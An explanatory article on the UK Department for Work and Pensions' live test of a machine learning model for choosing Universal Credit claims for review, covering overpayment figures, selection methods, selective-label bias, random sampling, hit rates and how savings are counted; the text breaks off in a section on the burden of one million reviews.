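# The UK test of an AI model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for review

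## Universal Credit, its overpayments and the November 2026 disclosure

Universal Credit is the UK's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, whether or not they have a job. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays it and, since 2022, has run a programme called Targeted Case Review, in which staff check claims already in payment for fraud and error. DWP is now testing a machine learning model that helps staff choose which claims to review. Such models find patterns in past cases and use them to estimate which current cases are likely to be wrong.

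The test became public through a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines government spending. In it, Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary and most senior civil servant, said that the model was in a "limited live test". The Independent reported this on 18 November 2026. Healey was fairly new to the post; the Cabinet Office's *New Permanent Secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions Appointed* (2026) announced her appointment on 11 June. This description of the letter is based on press accounts, not the letter itself.

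Healey presented the model as an aid to selection. DWP says the model only helps to select cases and staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Healey also promised to consider alternatives if the model underperforms. DWP refuses to publish the criteria for selecting claims.

The assurance about staff matters most after selection. But selection itself burdens claimants, who must send in evidence and can have payments suspended if they miss the deadline, so a model that only helps select claims can still do harm if it selects badly. The word "live" ordinarily implies real claims, so some people may already have gone through a review that the model helped bring about. The commitment to look at alternatives is useful only if people outside DWP can find out what counts as underperforming.

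Less than four weeks before the news broke, DWP had answered a question in Parliament on nearly the same subject. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (the nine traits, such as age, disability and race, on which equality law forbids discrimination). In the reply of 22 October, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood gave no figures and wrote that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the existence of the selection model, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation. But staff who suspect fraud during a review pass the claim to DWP's counter-fraud team, so the statement's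 accuracy depends heavily on the word "directly". Greenwood also listed Targeted Case Reviews among DWP's measures against fraud and error, without mentioning any model. If the test was already under way, her reply did not reveal it.

In 2025 the National Audit Office, the independent body that audits government departments for Parliament, published *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. According to the report, DWP had one machine learning model in live use and four more in development and testing. The live one is the Advances model, which since May 2022 has flagged risky requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. Three of the other four targeted particular areas of fraud loss in Universal Credit. The fourth was to support DWP's work to "detect and correct fraud and error" in Universal Credit claims, which is almost word for word how the report describes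 Targeted Case Review elsewhere. DWP expected to decide in 2025-26 whether to put these models into live service. The fourth is probably the model Healey wrote about, so a close reader of official reports might have known of it already. This is an inference from wording and timing, and the report does not name the model.

The main critics raise concerns about bias, secrecy and the stress of being reviewed. Public Law Project, a legal charity, discusses bias in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch criticised secrecy in reports covered by Computer Weekly. One claimant described the stress of being reviewed in Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). Little of this is evidence about the selection model, because Public Law Project was writing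 about the Advances model and the claimant's complaint is about the reviews, regardless of how DWP chose her.

### What Universal Credit pays, and why the amount moves

Universal Credit merged six older benefits and tax credits into a single monthly payment. It reached the whole country in 2018, and the last of the Tax Credits it replaced ended in April 2025. To work out an award, DWP starts with a standard allowance, adds amounts for things like children, rent and health conditions that limit work, then deducts amounts based on what the household earns and owns. It recalculates the award every month.

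Universal Credit falls by 55p for each pound of take-home pay. Claimants who have children, or whose health limits their work, can earn a certain amount before the reduction starts. A claimant without that allowance who takes home an extra £200 in a month loses £110. DWP gets most employees' pay figures from the tax authority, which gets them from employers. Self-employed claimants have to report their own income and expenses each month, and DWP has no comparable data to check their reports against.

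Savings below £6,000 do not affect a Universal Credit award. Above that, every £250 or part of £250 reduces the monthly award by £4.35, so a household with £10,000 in savings receives £69.60 a month less. Entitlement normally stops above £16,000.

Two people who live together as a couple must claim jointly. DWP then counts the earnings and savings of both, and the standard allowance for a couple is smaller than two single allowances combined. A woman whose partner moves in can lose some or all of her award from that month on, even though her own income has not changed. Help with housing costs depends on the rent, certain service charges and who else lives in the home.

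A claimant who answered every question truthfully in January may be overpaid by June because a partner has moved in or an inheritance has arrived and nobody has told DWP. According to the National Audit Office, the reviews showed that failure to report changes regularly was a key source of error. DWP's response is to ask claimants at intervals to confirm that their details are still right, which it calls "periodic redeclaration". It expects this to save around £1 billion over five years.

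Parliament has tied benefits closely to people's circumstances so that money goes to those who need it, but the auditors point out that the resulting complexity confuses both claimants and officials. A flat payment to everyone would produce far fewer overpayments but would cost much more.

### Fraud, claimant error and official error

An overpayment is any benefit paid above what the claimant was entitled to. DWP classes overpayments as fraud, claimant error or official error. An overpayment is fraud if DWP considers that the claimant should reasonably have known they were not entitled to the money. It is claimant error if the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, but DWP believes there was no fraudulent intent. It is official error if it was caused by a mistake, delay or other action by DWP, a local authority or HM Revenue & Customs.

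The first definition rests on an official's judgement about what a claimant ought to have realised, and does not require a conviction, a prosecution or even an accusation. Two officials could reasonably disagree about the same undeclared £300. Published totals for "fraud" are scaled up from a sample of these judgements.

The line between the other two categories can also be hard to draw. Disability News Service reported the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane. After a review that ended in July 2025, which looked at income from her lodger and DWP's treatment of the service charges on her flat, DWP told her to repay nearly £2,000. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that DWP has failed to resolve, later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about service charges, and ordered an apology and a payment of £250. When a claimant follows wrong advice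 from DWP, the resulting entry on her claim may look just like her own mistake. Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, DWP can recover a Universal Credit overpayment even when its own error caused it.

The latest figures for fraud, claimant error and official error cover all benefits together, including the State Pension, where errors are rare. The junior minister Andrew Western (2026) told Parliament on 14 May 2026 that in the financial year 2025-26 fraud was 2.2% of benefit spending, claimant error 0.6% and official error 0.4%. Fraud in DWP's broad sense therefore makes up a little over two-thirds of what DWP overpays. Universal Credit's overall overpayment rate is much higher than the rate across all benefits.

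DWP also underpaid claimants by 0.4% of benefit expenditure in the same year. It estimates that claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion that they could have received had they told DWP their correct circumstances. DWP calls this "unfulfilled eligibility" and has counted it separately from underpayments since 2024.

### The overpayment rate before and after the pandemic

Each year, DWP estimates how much it overpays by closely checking a sample of claims and scaling up the result. The rates below are percentages of spending and come from the National Audit Office for the years to 2024-25 and from Western for 2025-26.

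| Financial year | Universal Credit overpaid | All benefits overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| 2019-20 | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| 2020-21 | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| 2021-22 | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| 2022-23 | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| 2023-24 | 12.4% | 3.6% |
| 2024-25 | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| 2025-26 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Overpayments jumped in 2020 because claims surged when the COVID-19 pandemic began and DWP suspended some of its controls to pay people quickly. DWP accepted at the time that fraud and error would rise. The auditors attribute the later fall to the return of those controls and to more counter-fraud work.

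I would be tempted to leave it there, were it not for the cash figures.

DWP overpaid an estimated £6.41 billion of Universal Credit in 2023-24 and almost the same amount, £6.35 billion, in 2024-25. The overpayment rate fell by 2.7 percentage points because total spending on the benefit grew, from roughly £52 billion to £65 billion on these figures. Many of the new claims came from people moving from Tax Credits. Better controls may well have kept losses flat as the benefit expanded, but the rate would have fallen without them if the new claims were more accurate than average. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

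Western noted that 8.5% is below pre-pandemic levels and below the 9.1% that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, had predicted. Both statements are correct, but the rate is only 0.2 points below that of 2018-19, and DWP estimates these rates from samples and revises them whenever it changes its methods. DWP's aim, restated in 2022, was to cut fraud and error in Universal Credit to 6.5%.

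For benefits as a whole, how the current overpayment rate of 3.2% compares with 2019-20 depends on the baseline. It is well above the official 2019-20 figure of 2.4%. DWP prefers a baseline of 3.1%, which includes Tax Credit overpayments, arguing that many of those losses have since moved into Universal Credit. That argument has some merit, but the Tax Credit system overpaid people during the year by design and corrected the amounts afterwards, so the higher baseline includes money that nobody would call fraud or error.

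Three causes accounted for nearly 60% of Universal Credit overpayments in 2024-25. The largest, at £1,621 million, was earnings that claimants, mainly self-employed people, had not fully declared. Undeclared partners accounted for £1,164 million, and undeclared savings and other financial assets for £938 million. For all three, DWP relies heavily on what claimants tell it.

DWP has also argued that society is becoming more tolerant of fraud, and its forecasts assume that the underlying propensity to commit fraud grows by 5% a year. It cites the British Social Attitudes Survey, in which the share of people who saw little or nothing wrong in failing to report £3,000 of earnings rose between 2016 and 2022. The Public Accounts Committee replied in January 2025 that a growing propensity need not lead to growing losses. The rate has fallen since then, which supports the committee's point, although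 DWP's assumption could still be right because it was adding checks throughout.

### The growth of Targeted Case Reviews

DWP can use a sample of claims to estimate its losses, but the estimate doesn't show which claims are wrong. In 2024-25 DWP recorded new overpayments to about a million Universal Credit claimants. These were worth £1.35 billion, around a fifth of the estimated loss for the year. Someone has to look at individual claims to find the rest.

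The guide *Targeted Case Review*, from the advice and training organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, describes a Targeted Case Review as a check that people are getting the correct amount, which may reveal overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. The Unit has worked with the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School on a two-year study of the reviews. The project's report came out in September 2026, two months before news of the AI model.

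The programme began in February 2022 at one site with seven review agents, the staff who carry out the checks. That May, DWP announced plans for a team of 2,000. The programme had nearly 900 agents at 17 sites by the end of the 2022-23 financial year, and 3,100 at 25 sites by April 2024. At that scale, it was competing for recruits with the rest of DWP, which also needed work coaches and other staff to run a growing benefits system. Office space was also becoming a problem.

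In June 2024 DWP hired TP, the outsourcing company formerly known as Teleperformance, to supply more agents as needed until June 2028. By January 2025 TP had the equivalent of about 2,600 full-time agents on the work. They reviewed nearly 155,000 cases between September 2024 and March 2025, at a cost of around £42 million. The National Audit Office puts the combined total for DWP and TP at 6,061 full-time-equivalent agents in 2024-25. The number of completed reviews grew even faster than staffing, from 25,000 in 2022-23 to 202,000 in 2023-24 and 924,000 in 2024-25.

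The end date of the reviews has also moved. DWP's first savings estimate, in December 2021, ran to 2026-27, and a later one ran to March 2030. The November 2025 Budget then extended the reviews by a year, to 2031, as PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) and Civil Service World's *Budget* reported. The same Budget created a similar programme for Pension Credit, the means-tested benefit for pensioners, to run from 2026 to 2029.

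The programme would be hard to shrink, partly for financial reasons. The government has set aside £6.7 billion for DWP's work on fraud and error between 2020-21 and 2028-29, with just over half of it for the three years from 2026-27. It granted the money on the understanding that this work would reduce benefit spending, and the Office for Budget Responsibility has already included the expected savings in its forecasts. TP's contract ends well before the reviews do. Unless DWP extends the contract or finds other staff, it will have to get more out of each review, which it could do with a model that identified incorrect claims more reliably. DWP therefore has a clear incentive to test such a model, though it has not publicly given this as its reason.

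## How claims are chosen for review and what the model adds

The Targeted Case Review programme has run without machine learning for most of its history. In *Universal Credit*, Western (2024) told Parliament in December 2024 that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to pick cases. DWP's computers were still picking claims by "simple business rules or random selection" when the National Audit Office gathered evidence between March and September 2025. The programme had completed 1.15 million reviews by March 2025. Because the selection model adds to a working system, the fair comparison is with the earlier rules.

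### Random claims first, then risk rules

DWP created the reviews in response to the fraud and error that built up during the pandemic. According to a June 2022 paper for the Universal Credit Programme Board, the first agents reviewed claims picked at random. The early papers do not show that DWP started with claims made in 2020, when it had suspended some of its checks. About 180 completed reviews gave DWP an early idea of what the review programme might find.

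Tests on targeted claims were due to begin that month. These claims came from the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, a DWP unit that analyses data for signs of fraud and error. The reviews used those of the unit's risk rules that picked out "higher risk behaviour" without pointing to a specific fraud or error. If DWP already knew of a particular mistake, staff could deal with it without a full review.

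Officials planned to compare the targeted claims with the random ones on how often they were wrong and how much benefit spending each review saved, "to find the most lucrative". So DWP wanted to save money as well as find mistakes, and those goals can favour different selection rules. A rule that finds a few claims overpaid by £400 a month may save more than one that finds many overpaid by £5. Anyone who builds a model for the same job must also choose between these goals, because a model that estimates the chance of any error will rank claims differently from one that estimates the size of the loss.

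As the programme grew, DWP looked for weak points in the Universal Credit process where reviews would bring the best return. By 2025 it was using rules to find claims with activity, behaviour or circumstances that suggested a higher risk of error. It also kept choosing some claims at random to check for new types of error.

### Data matching, fixed rules and learning from past cases

DWP also looks for wrong claims through data matching, which compares its own records with those of other organisations. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together how DWP does this from 51 freedom of information requests. DWP has agreements with other public bodies to identify fraud and error involving housing, students, mortgages and immigration. It uses a credit reference agency to look for undeclared partners, and has agreements with banks to detect undeclared savings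 and claimants who are abroad.

A match produces a specific discrepancy. For example, a claimant has told DWP that she lives alone, but a credit file lists a man at her address. There may be an innocent explanation (he moved out and never told his bank), but an official knows what to ask about. It is unclear how many of these discrepancies reach Targeted Case Review. According to a 2023 disclosure that Currie and Spring discuss, a separate team matched data on claims in payment. The National Audit Office also lists interviews prompted by data matching separately from the reviews.

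A fixed rule needs no second set of records. An invented example is a rule to review every self-employed claimant who has reported identical earnings for twelve months. Someone at DWP writes the rule and can explain why it picked a claim. That person may well have used statistics to decide the rule was worth having, as DWP's analysts do, but the computer then applies it exactly as written.

With a machine learning model, a training program works through past cases and calculates how much weight to give each fact, so nobody has to write a rule that identical earnings are suspicious. It can find combinations of facts that no official would have thought of, and it can grade claims from low to high risk, where a simple rule only sorts them into two groups. But DWP may find it harder to explain why a particular claim was flagged, and the quality of the result depends heavily on which past cases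 were used.

All three methods use algorithms in the ordinary sense, since a computer follows instructions in each. Western's denial in 2024 covered only risk scoring, and automated selection was already routine by then.

DWP could identify some overpayments from records it already holds, without a model to predict them. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimate that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 because it failed to take account of income from other benefits. DWP pays many of those benefits itself, so it could prevent much of this loss by linking its records properly. However, on a visit to a service centre, the auditors saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to connect records about the same person.

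### How a supervised risk model works

DWP has described one of its models, the Advances model, in some detail. This model checks requests for advance payments. The description is the best available guide to how DWP builds such models, but the selection model may be built differently. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), calls the Advances model a "supervised binary classifier". It is "supervised" because it learns from past cases whose outcomes are known, and "binary" because it sorts requests into two categories, high risk of fraud or not.

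Building a review model starts with past cases, each labelled with its outcome. The obvious labels would be "correct" and "incorrect". For the Advances model, DWP used the outcomes of past advance requests. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the training material as historical claimant data and fraud referrals.

These labels record officials' decisions, which are not always correct. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused the payment. Staff may have refused some honest people who could not prove their case. If so, the model would learn to treat similar people as likely fraudsters.

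The same problem could be worse for reviews. When DWP estimates its savings from counter-fraud work, it allows for people who it suspects closed their claims because it started checking them. If it also labels these claims "incorrect" in the model's training data, the model could end up selecting people who are likely to give up when asked for documents. DWP has not said how it labels these claims.

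The model's inputs are the facts about each case that it can use. They have to be facts that DWP would have had before the decision, or the model will seem to work in testing but fail in use. DWP describes the inputs to the Advances model only as "claim characteristics". Age is the only protected characteristic among them, and DWP says it is included because age can affect the size of the advance.

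Training then sets the weights. DWP withholds the design of the Advances model, so the arithmetic here comes from logistic regression, one of the simplest and oldest methods, with invented numbers. Suppose a model has two inputs, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false: whether the claimant is self-employed, and whether they have gone a year without reporting a change. The model adds up a total:

z = −3 + 1.2 × (self-employed) + 0.8 × (no change reported)

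It converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A claim with neither feature gets a score of about 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of being incorrect. Self-employment alone raises that to 14%, and both features together raise it to 27%. The training program sets the numbers −3, 1.2 and 0.8 to make the scores fit the labels of past cases as closely as possible. Developers normally hold back some past cases and test the finished model on them, because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. Real models use many more inputs, and some use methods too complex to write out in one line.

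Once in service, the Advances model receives the details of each new request from the Universal Credit system and returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold set by DWP, DWP pauses the payment and a caseworker looks at the evidence and decides. The threshold is a policy choice. Lowering it catches more fraud but also delays payments to more honest people.

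For reviews, ranking claims would make more sense than setting a score threshold. DWP has a limited number of review agents, each completing about one case a day, so it needs to use their time on the claims most worth checking. It could score the whole caseload and review the highest-scoring claims first. The number of agents would then determine how far down the list the reviews went, and a claim with a modest score might be left out one year and selected the next because DWP had hired more agents.

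DWP says the model only helps to select cases, IBTimes UK reported. In 2024-25, DWP was completing around 3,700 reviews per working day, and under the old rules computers identified the claims automatically. At that volume, officials probably don't consider each claim individually before its review starts. It is more likely that staff decide how many high-scoring claims to take, or which rules to combine with the score. Staff would then still control the list as a whole, but nobody would check whether a particular person should be on it. This is an inference from the numbers, and a small test could work quite differently.

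Finally, DWP uses the outcomes of caseworkers' reviews as new labels. It retrains the Advances model if the model's performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. The 2025 assessment found disparities, and DWP said it would retrain the model.

The two jobs differ in ways that limit the comparison. The Advances model flags possible fraud in new requests, before DWP pays any money. Reviews cover claims that may have been running for years, and they check for honest mistakes and DWP's own errors as well as fraud. They can also reveal underpayments. Confirmed fraud in advances is also rare. In a letter reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, said staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, while DWP paid 1.4 million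 advances in 2024-25 alone. Incorrect Universal Credit claims are much more common, which gives a selection model more examples to learn from. But claims can be incorrect in so many different ways that the pattern may be harder to learn.

### Claims that nobody reviewed

A review model can learn only from claims that someone chose to review, because DWP does not know whether the payment was right for the others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It matters because DWP chose most of the reviewed claims using rules that mark claims as risky, rather than at random.

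Suppose there are 50,000 claims from self-employed people and 50,000 from employees, and one in five claims in each group is wrong. An old rule sends 9,000 of the self-employed claims and 1,000 of the employee claims for review. Agents find 1,800 incorrect claims in the first group and 200 in the second. If a careless developer labels every unreviewed claim "correct", the self-employed appear nine times as risky, although both groups have the same error rate. A model trained on those labels therefore sends even more self-employed claims for review. The next round of results contains still more errors by self-employed people and hardly any by employees, and training on these results reinforces an apparent difference in risk that came from the old rule.

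A competent developer would avoid that mistake by using only the reviewed claims, which show a 20% error rate in both groups. This works if the 1,000 employees' claims were typical of the rest, but the estimate will be off if DWP picked them because something about them was odd. If the old rules never sent a type of claim for review, there are no labels for it, and the model has to extrapolate from claims that look similar.

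The feedback loop can also cause problems without any initial mistake. For example, a new kind of error might spread among claims with low scores, perhaps because a change in the rules on housing costs has confused people. Few of those claims would be reviewed, so few of the errors would be found, and retraining would not raise the scores. The reviews that did take place would still find plenty of errors, so the results would look good.

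DWP is better placed than many organisations that try this. It has completed a very large number of reviews, some of them on claims chosen at random. Its selection rules also ran on recorded data, so its analysts should be able to work out why the system picked a claim. It is unclear whether they have used these advantages.

### Why random reviews help

A random sample deals with both problems because every claim has a known chance of selection, whatever its score from the model. Suppose DWP reviews all the claims with high scores, plus a random one in every hundred of the remaining 100,000. If reviewers find errors in 150 of those 1,000 randomly chosen claims, about 15,000 of the 100,000 are probably incorrect. DWP could not estimate this number by reviewing only high-scoring claims.

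Random reviews can improve training as well as measurement. In the example, each randomly chosen claim represents a hundred others, so a developer can give it a hundred times the weight of a claim that was certain to be reviewed. The weighted training data then resemble the whole caseload. If a new error is spreading among low-scoring claims, the sample will include some of the affected claims, and the developer can use them to train the next version of the model.

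Small samples are imprecise, though. With 1,000 random reviews, the 15% error rate in the example would be accurate to within about two percentage points. For a group with only 50 claims in the sample, the margin would be about ten points, wide enough to hide all but very large differences. Random reviews also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the example, 850 claimants send in their documents and the agent finds no error. But without random reviews, nobody could tell whether the model was selecting the wrong people for review.

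In the Advances system, DWP measures the model's performance against a random control group. Caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk and control requests, without risk scores, and DWP does not tell them that the model generated a referral. This is meant to reduce human bias. Caseworkers who knew a request had a high score might look harder for problems and find more of them, which would seem to confirm the score. DWP does not say whether it also uses the control group for training.

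As of autumn 2025, Targeted Case Review still selected some claims at random. In principle, DWP could also train a model on the random sample it uses to estimate annual losses. That estimate counts discrepancies as small as 10p, so DWP would first have to decide which errors were worth predicting. DWP has not disclosed whether the live test uses either sample, or whether review agents know how the system picked the claims they review.

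### Where the tested model probably came from

DWP had been working on other models for years before the test became public. Currie and Spring list four that were in the pilot phase when the freedom of information requests were made, covering undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital. UKAuthority's account of an earlier audit report lists the same four subjects.

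The National Audit Office listed a slightly different set of four models in October 2025. Three covered self-employed earnings, financial assets and undeclared partners, and had been in development since 2022-23. The fourth was the general model for detecting and correcting fraud and error, rather than a model for housing.

No known source identifies the model in the live test as any of these, so the link to the general model is an inference. A review checks the whole claim, so it would make sense to select for any kind of error, which also supports the link. But the other models could also help to choose claims for review. A high score for an undeclared partner is a good reason to check a claim, and DWP could combine several scores into one. DWP could also have started work on a new model in the thirteen months between the audit report and the news of the test.

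It is also unclear when the test began. The National Audit Office's July 2026 report on DWP's accounts does not mention the four models, although DWP had expected to decide on their live use by then. In its 2025 fairness assessment, DWP called the Advances model the only machine learning model "currently deployed at scale into live service", and it used nearly the same words in a later written parliamentary answer. A smaller live test could already have been running when DWP made either statement, because both cover only models deployed "at scale".

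### The minister's answer of October 2026

In a written answer of 22 October, published by UK Parliament, Lilian Greenwood said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That seems hard to reconcile with the live test. Her answer was narrower than the question from Ben Spencer, who had not mentioned fraud or direct referral.

Both statements can be true, because a claim that the model helps to select goes to a review agent first. The model may influence who is investigated, but a person makes the referral. The test also may not have started by 22 October, in which case there were no results to disclose.

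The distinction has some substance, because a fraud investigation can end in criminal sanctions and most people would much rather have a review. But the wording excludes even the Advances model, whose purpose is to flag requests that may be fraudulent, because it sends them to a caseworker who decides on payment. An MP could easily have concluded from the answer that DWP had no model for flagging possible fraud. DWP was using one daily, and Schofield had already told MPs that around 7,000 requests had been rejected. Greenwood could have repeated that figure and explained why she did not count it.

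The question Western answered in 2024 was more relevant because it was about selection for Targeted Case Review. DWP would probably give a different answer if asked again during the live test.

### What DWP has not disclosed

DWP has not made public the following facts about the selection model and its test:

- The type of model, including whether it produces a risk score for each claim and whether it predicts any error, fraud alone or the amount of money at stake.
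- The inputs, including whether it uses age, nationality, health or data from outside DWP.
- The size of the test: how many claims the model has scored and how many people have gone through a review as a result.
- The start date and planned duration.
- The criteria for success, including whether the model has to beat random selection or the existing rules, and how poor a result would lead DWP to drop it.

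## How often reviews find an incorrect payment

Agents find about one in five reviewed claims to be incorrect. "Incorrect" covers underpaid claims as well as overpaid ones. This share is the hit rate, and DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives it for the programme's first three financial years. The expected rates in the last column come from the National Audit Office, which had access to DWP's internal performance data.

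| Financial year | Reviews completed | Incorrect claims | Hit rate | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% | 34% |
| 2023-24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% | 25% |
| 2024-25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% | 24% |
| All three years | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% | not set |

DWP expected the rate to fall as the programme grew. A department that reviews the most doubtful claims first will have to move on to less doubtful ones. But the rate fell further than planned in 2024-25, when DWP more than quadrupled the number of reviews and took on thousands of new agents. There may also have been fewer errors to find, since the overpayment rate for Universal Credit dropped sharply that year. The published figures do not separate these causes.

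### The newer figure of 28%

In December 2025 Neil Couling, DWP's director general for services and fraud, told MPs that the hit rate had reached "about 28%" (transcript in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). He did not say what period this covered or how many reviews it was based on, so the figure deserves less weight than the earlier ones.

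Couling explained the rise by saying that DWP had tested the reviews with a "partial model" and was now running the "full model". By "model" he probably meant the review itself rather than machine learning, because Peter Schofield, then permanent secretary, had earlier described the change as "a full case review, rather than just a limited focus on certain elements". Couling also told the committee that DWP's work on machine learning was still exploratory. The 28% is therefore probably the rate at which reviews found an incorrect payment without the selection model, which makes it a better benchmark for the live test than 20%.

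His explanation also means that the hit rate depends on how thoroughly agents check claims, as well as on which claims they receive. An agent who looks only at earnings will miss £20,000 of undeclared savings that a full check should catch. If DWP makes its reviews more thorough during the live test, that could raise the hit rate even without any contribution from the model.

### Why a random sample found more errors

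In 2024-25, 24% of the Universal Credit claims in DWP's annual random sample were incorrect, compared with 20% of the claims in Targeted Case Reviews. The share of money overpaid was much lower, at 9.7%, because an incorrect claim is often wrong by only part of the award. Judging by the rates of incorrect claims alone, DWP would have found more of them by choosing claims to review at random.

DWP told the National Audit Office that the sample and the reviews have different aims and methods. The sample records any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger errors.

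This is a reasonable point, but small errors would have to be common to explain the gap. For targeting merely to match random selection, at least one in six of the incorrect claims in the sample would need to have errors too small for review agents to count. DWP's equality analysis of October 2024 justified the programme partly on the ground that targeting finds more error than random selection, by around 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 points from the 2024-25 hit rate leaves 8% for random reviews, a third of the rate the samplers found. Doing the same with the 2023-24 hit rate leaves 12%, or half the samplers' rate. So between half and two-thirds of the errors in the sample would have to be ones that review agents would disregard or miss.

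Some of them may well be trivial. But Couling's evidence to the Public Accounts Committee suggests another reason for the gap. When DWP first went back over claims made during the pandemic, he was puzzled that staff were finding so little fraud. Analysts told him that the checks on the annual sample were much more detailed, and he proposed running reviews the same way. He said DWP reached that standard only gradually. So some of the gap in 2024-25 probably arose because agents checked claims less thoroughly and passed some that a sampler would have marked as wrong.

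Chance is a less likely explanation. Couling said the annual sample was about 20,000 cases across several benefits. If 3,000 of those were Universal Credit claims, the 24% would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

DWP could settle the question by publishing how often reviews find an incorrect payment in the claims it picks at random within the review programme. The same agents check those claims to the same standard as the targeted ones. If the 12-point advantage comes from comparing these two groups, it is much stronger evidence for targeting than the annual sample is against it.

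### How DWP counts savings

DWP judges the programme mainly by how much benefit spending it saves. To calculate this, DWP adds the past overpayments that agents find to the future overpayments it believes they have prevented. It estimates the future overpayments by multiplying the weekly or monthly change in the award by how long it assumes the error would have continued.

Suppose an agent finds at the end of December that DWP has overpaid a claimant by £100 a month for eight months, or £800 in total. If DWP assumes that the error would have lasted another twelve months, it adds £1,200, for a total saving of £2,000. DWP counts the £800 as soon as the agent finds it, although the claimant may take years to repay it. The £1,200 depends on an assumption that nobody can check for an individual claim, because the claimant might have reported the change anyway in February.

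DWP publishes two totals that differ only in timing. One counts the whole £2,000 in the month when the agent found the error. The other counts each prevented payment in the month when DWP would have made it, so in the example £1,100 falls in the current financial year and £900 in the next.

| Financial year | Savings by date the error was found | Savings by date of the prevented payment |
|---|---|---|
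| 2022-23 | £37 million | £14 million |
| 2023-24 | £230 million | £89 million |
| 2024-25 | £901 million | £478 million |
| All three years | £1,168 million | £581 million |

The National Audit Office's £581 million and DWP's "over £1 billion" cover the same reviews. The auditors' figure is based on the method DWP uses to match the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts. In a May 2025 press release, DWP used the larger figure and described the incorrect payments as already "blocked". About half of that larger figure was for payments that would have been due after March 2025.

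A shift towards larger errors cannot explain why DWP's hit rate fell, because the average error did not grow. Dividing savings by incorrect claims, using the date-found method, gives about £4,800 per incorrect claim in each of the three years. Over that time, the hit rate fell by more than a third, and savings per review fell from about £1,500 to just under £1,000. DWP's argument that it is looking for larger errors could still help to explain why its hit rate is below that of the random sample, if it has always aimed at them.

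Couling also pointed out that savings were 11% ahead of plan, which is correct for the three years together. In 2024-25 alone, savings were 19% above plan and the number of reviews was 25% above plan, so DWP beat its target for the year by doing more reviews than it had planned.

### The £13.6 billion goal

DWP aims to save £13.6 billion through the reviews by March 2030. By March 2025 it had saved 4% of that, based on the £581 million figure. To meet the target, it needed to save an average of £2.6 billion a year for the next five years.

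The total published in November 2026 was £1.7 billion, probably based on the later dates, when DWP would have made the prevented payments. By that method, the programme has saved about £1.1 billion since March 2025. By the other method, it would have saved only around £530 million in more than a year, well below the £901 million for 2024-25, even though it was at full strength and the hit rate had reportedly risen. By either method, DWP now needs to save around £3 billion a year or more to reach its goal.

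If about 6,000 agents worked for a full year at the 2024-25 pace, and 28% of their reviews found an incorrect payment, the reviews would save roughly £1.9 billion, assuming the average saving per incorrect claim stayed the same. But Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that the reviews were "driving around £3 billion to £4 billion of savings every year". He also said that the Office for Budget Responsibility had examined the likely effect of DWP's measures in detail before including them in its forecast. DWP may have good grounds for expecting larger savings per review, but the published figures up to March 2025 do not show them.

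The goal is separate from the commitment to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030-31, which Lilian Greenwood mentioned in the October 2026 answer published by UK Parliament. That commitment covers all of DWP's work on fraud, error and debt.

### What the reviews cost

DWP spent around £358 million on the reviews from 2022-23 to 2024-25, including overheads and payments to TP. That is about £310 per review, or nearly £1,500 for each incorrect claim found. TP's reviews cost about £270 each, but TP's agents cannot decide what a claimant is entitled to. They hand cases that need such a decision back to DWP, whose staff time adds to the cost.

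Each pound spent produced £3.30 in savings by the date-found method and £1.60 by the other. Schofield said the civil service intended such measures to return £3 for every pound spent, so whether the programme meets that aim depends on the method. The £3.30 figure is fairer here because DWP pays for a review when it happens, while the payments the review prevents would have been made later. That figure still relies on DWP's assumption about how long errors last.

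Schofield also told MPs that the programme had initially returned £7 for each £1 spent. He later corrected this in a letter, saying that DWP had initially expected a return of that size but had not achieved it, according to a summary on the website Beyond the Vote (2026). His forecast of £3 billion to £4 billion a year, for annual spending of £300 million to £400 million, implies a return of about ten to one.

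### One million reviews

At a hit rate of 21%, one million reviews find 210,000 incorrect claims. In the other 790,000 reviews, claimants gather documents, send them in and possibly take a phone call, and the agent finds nothing to change.

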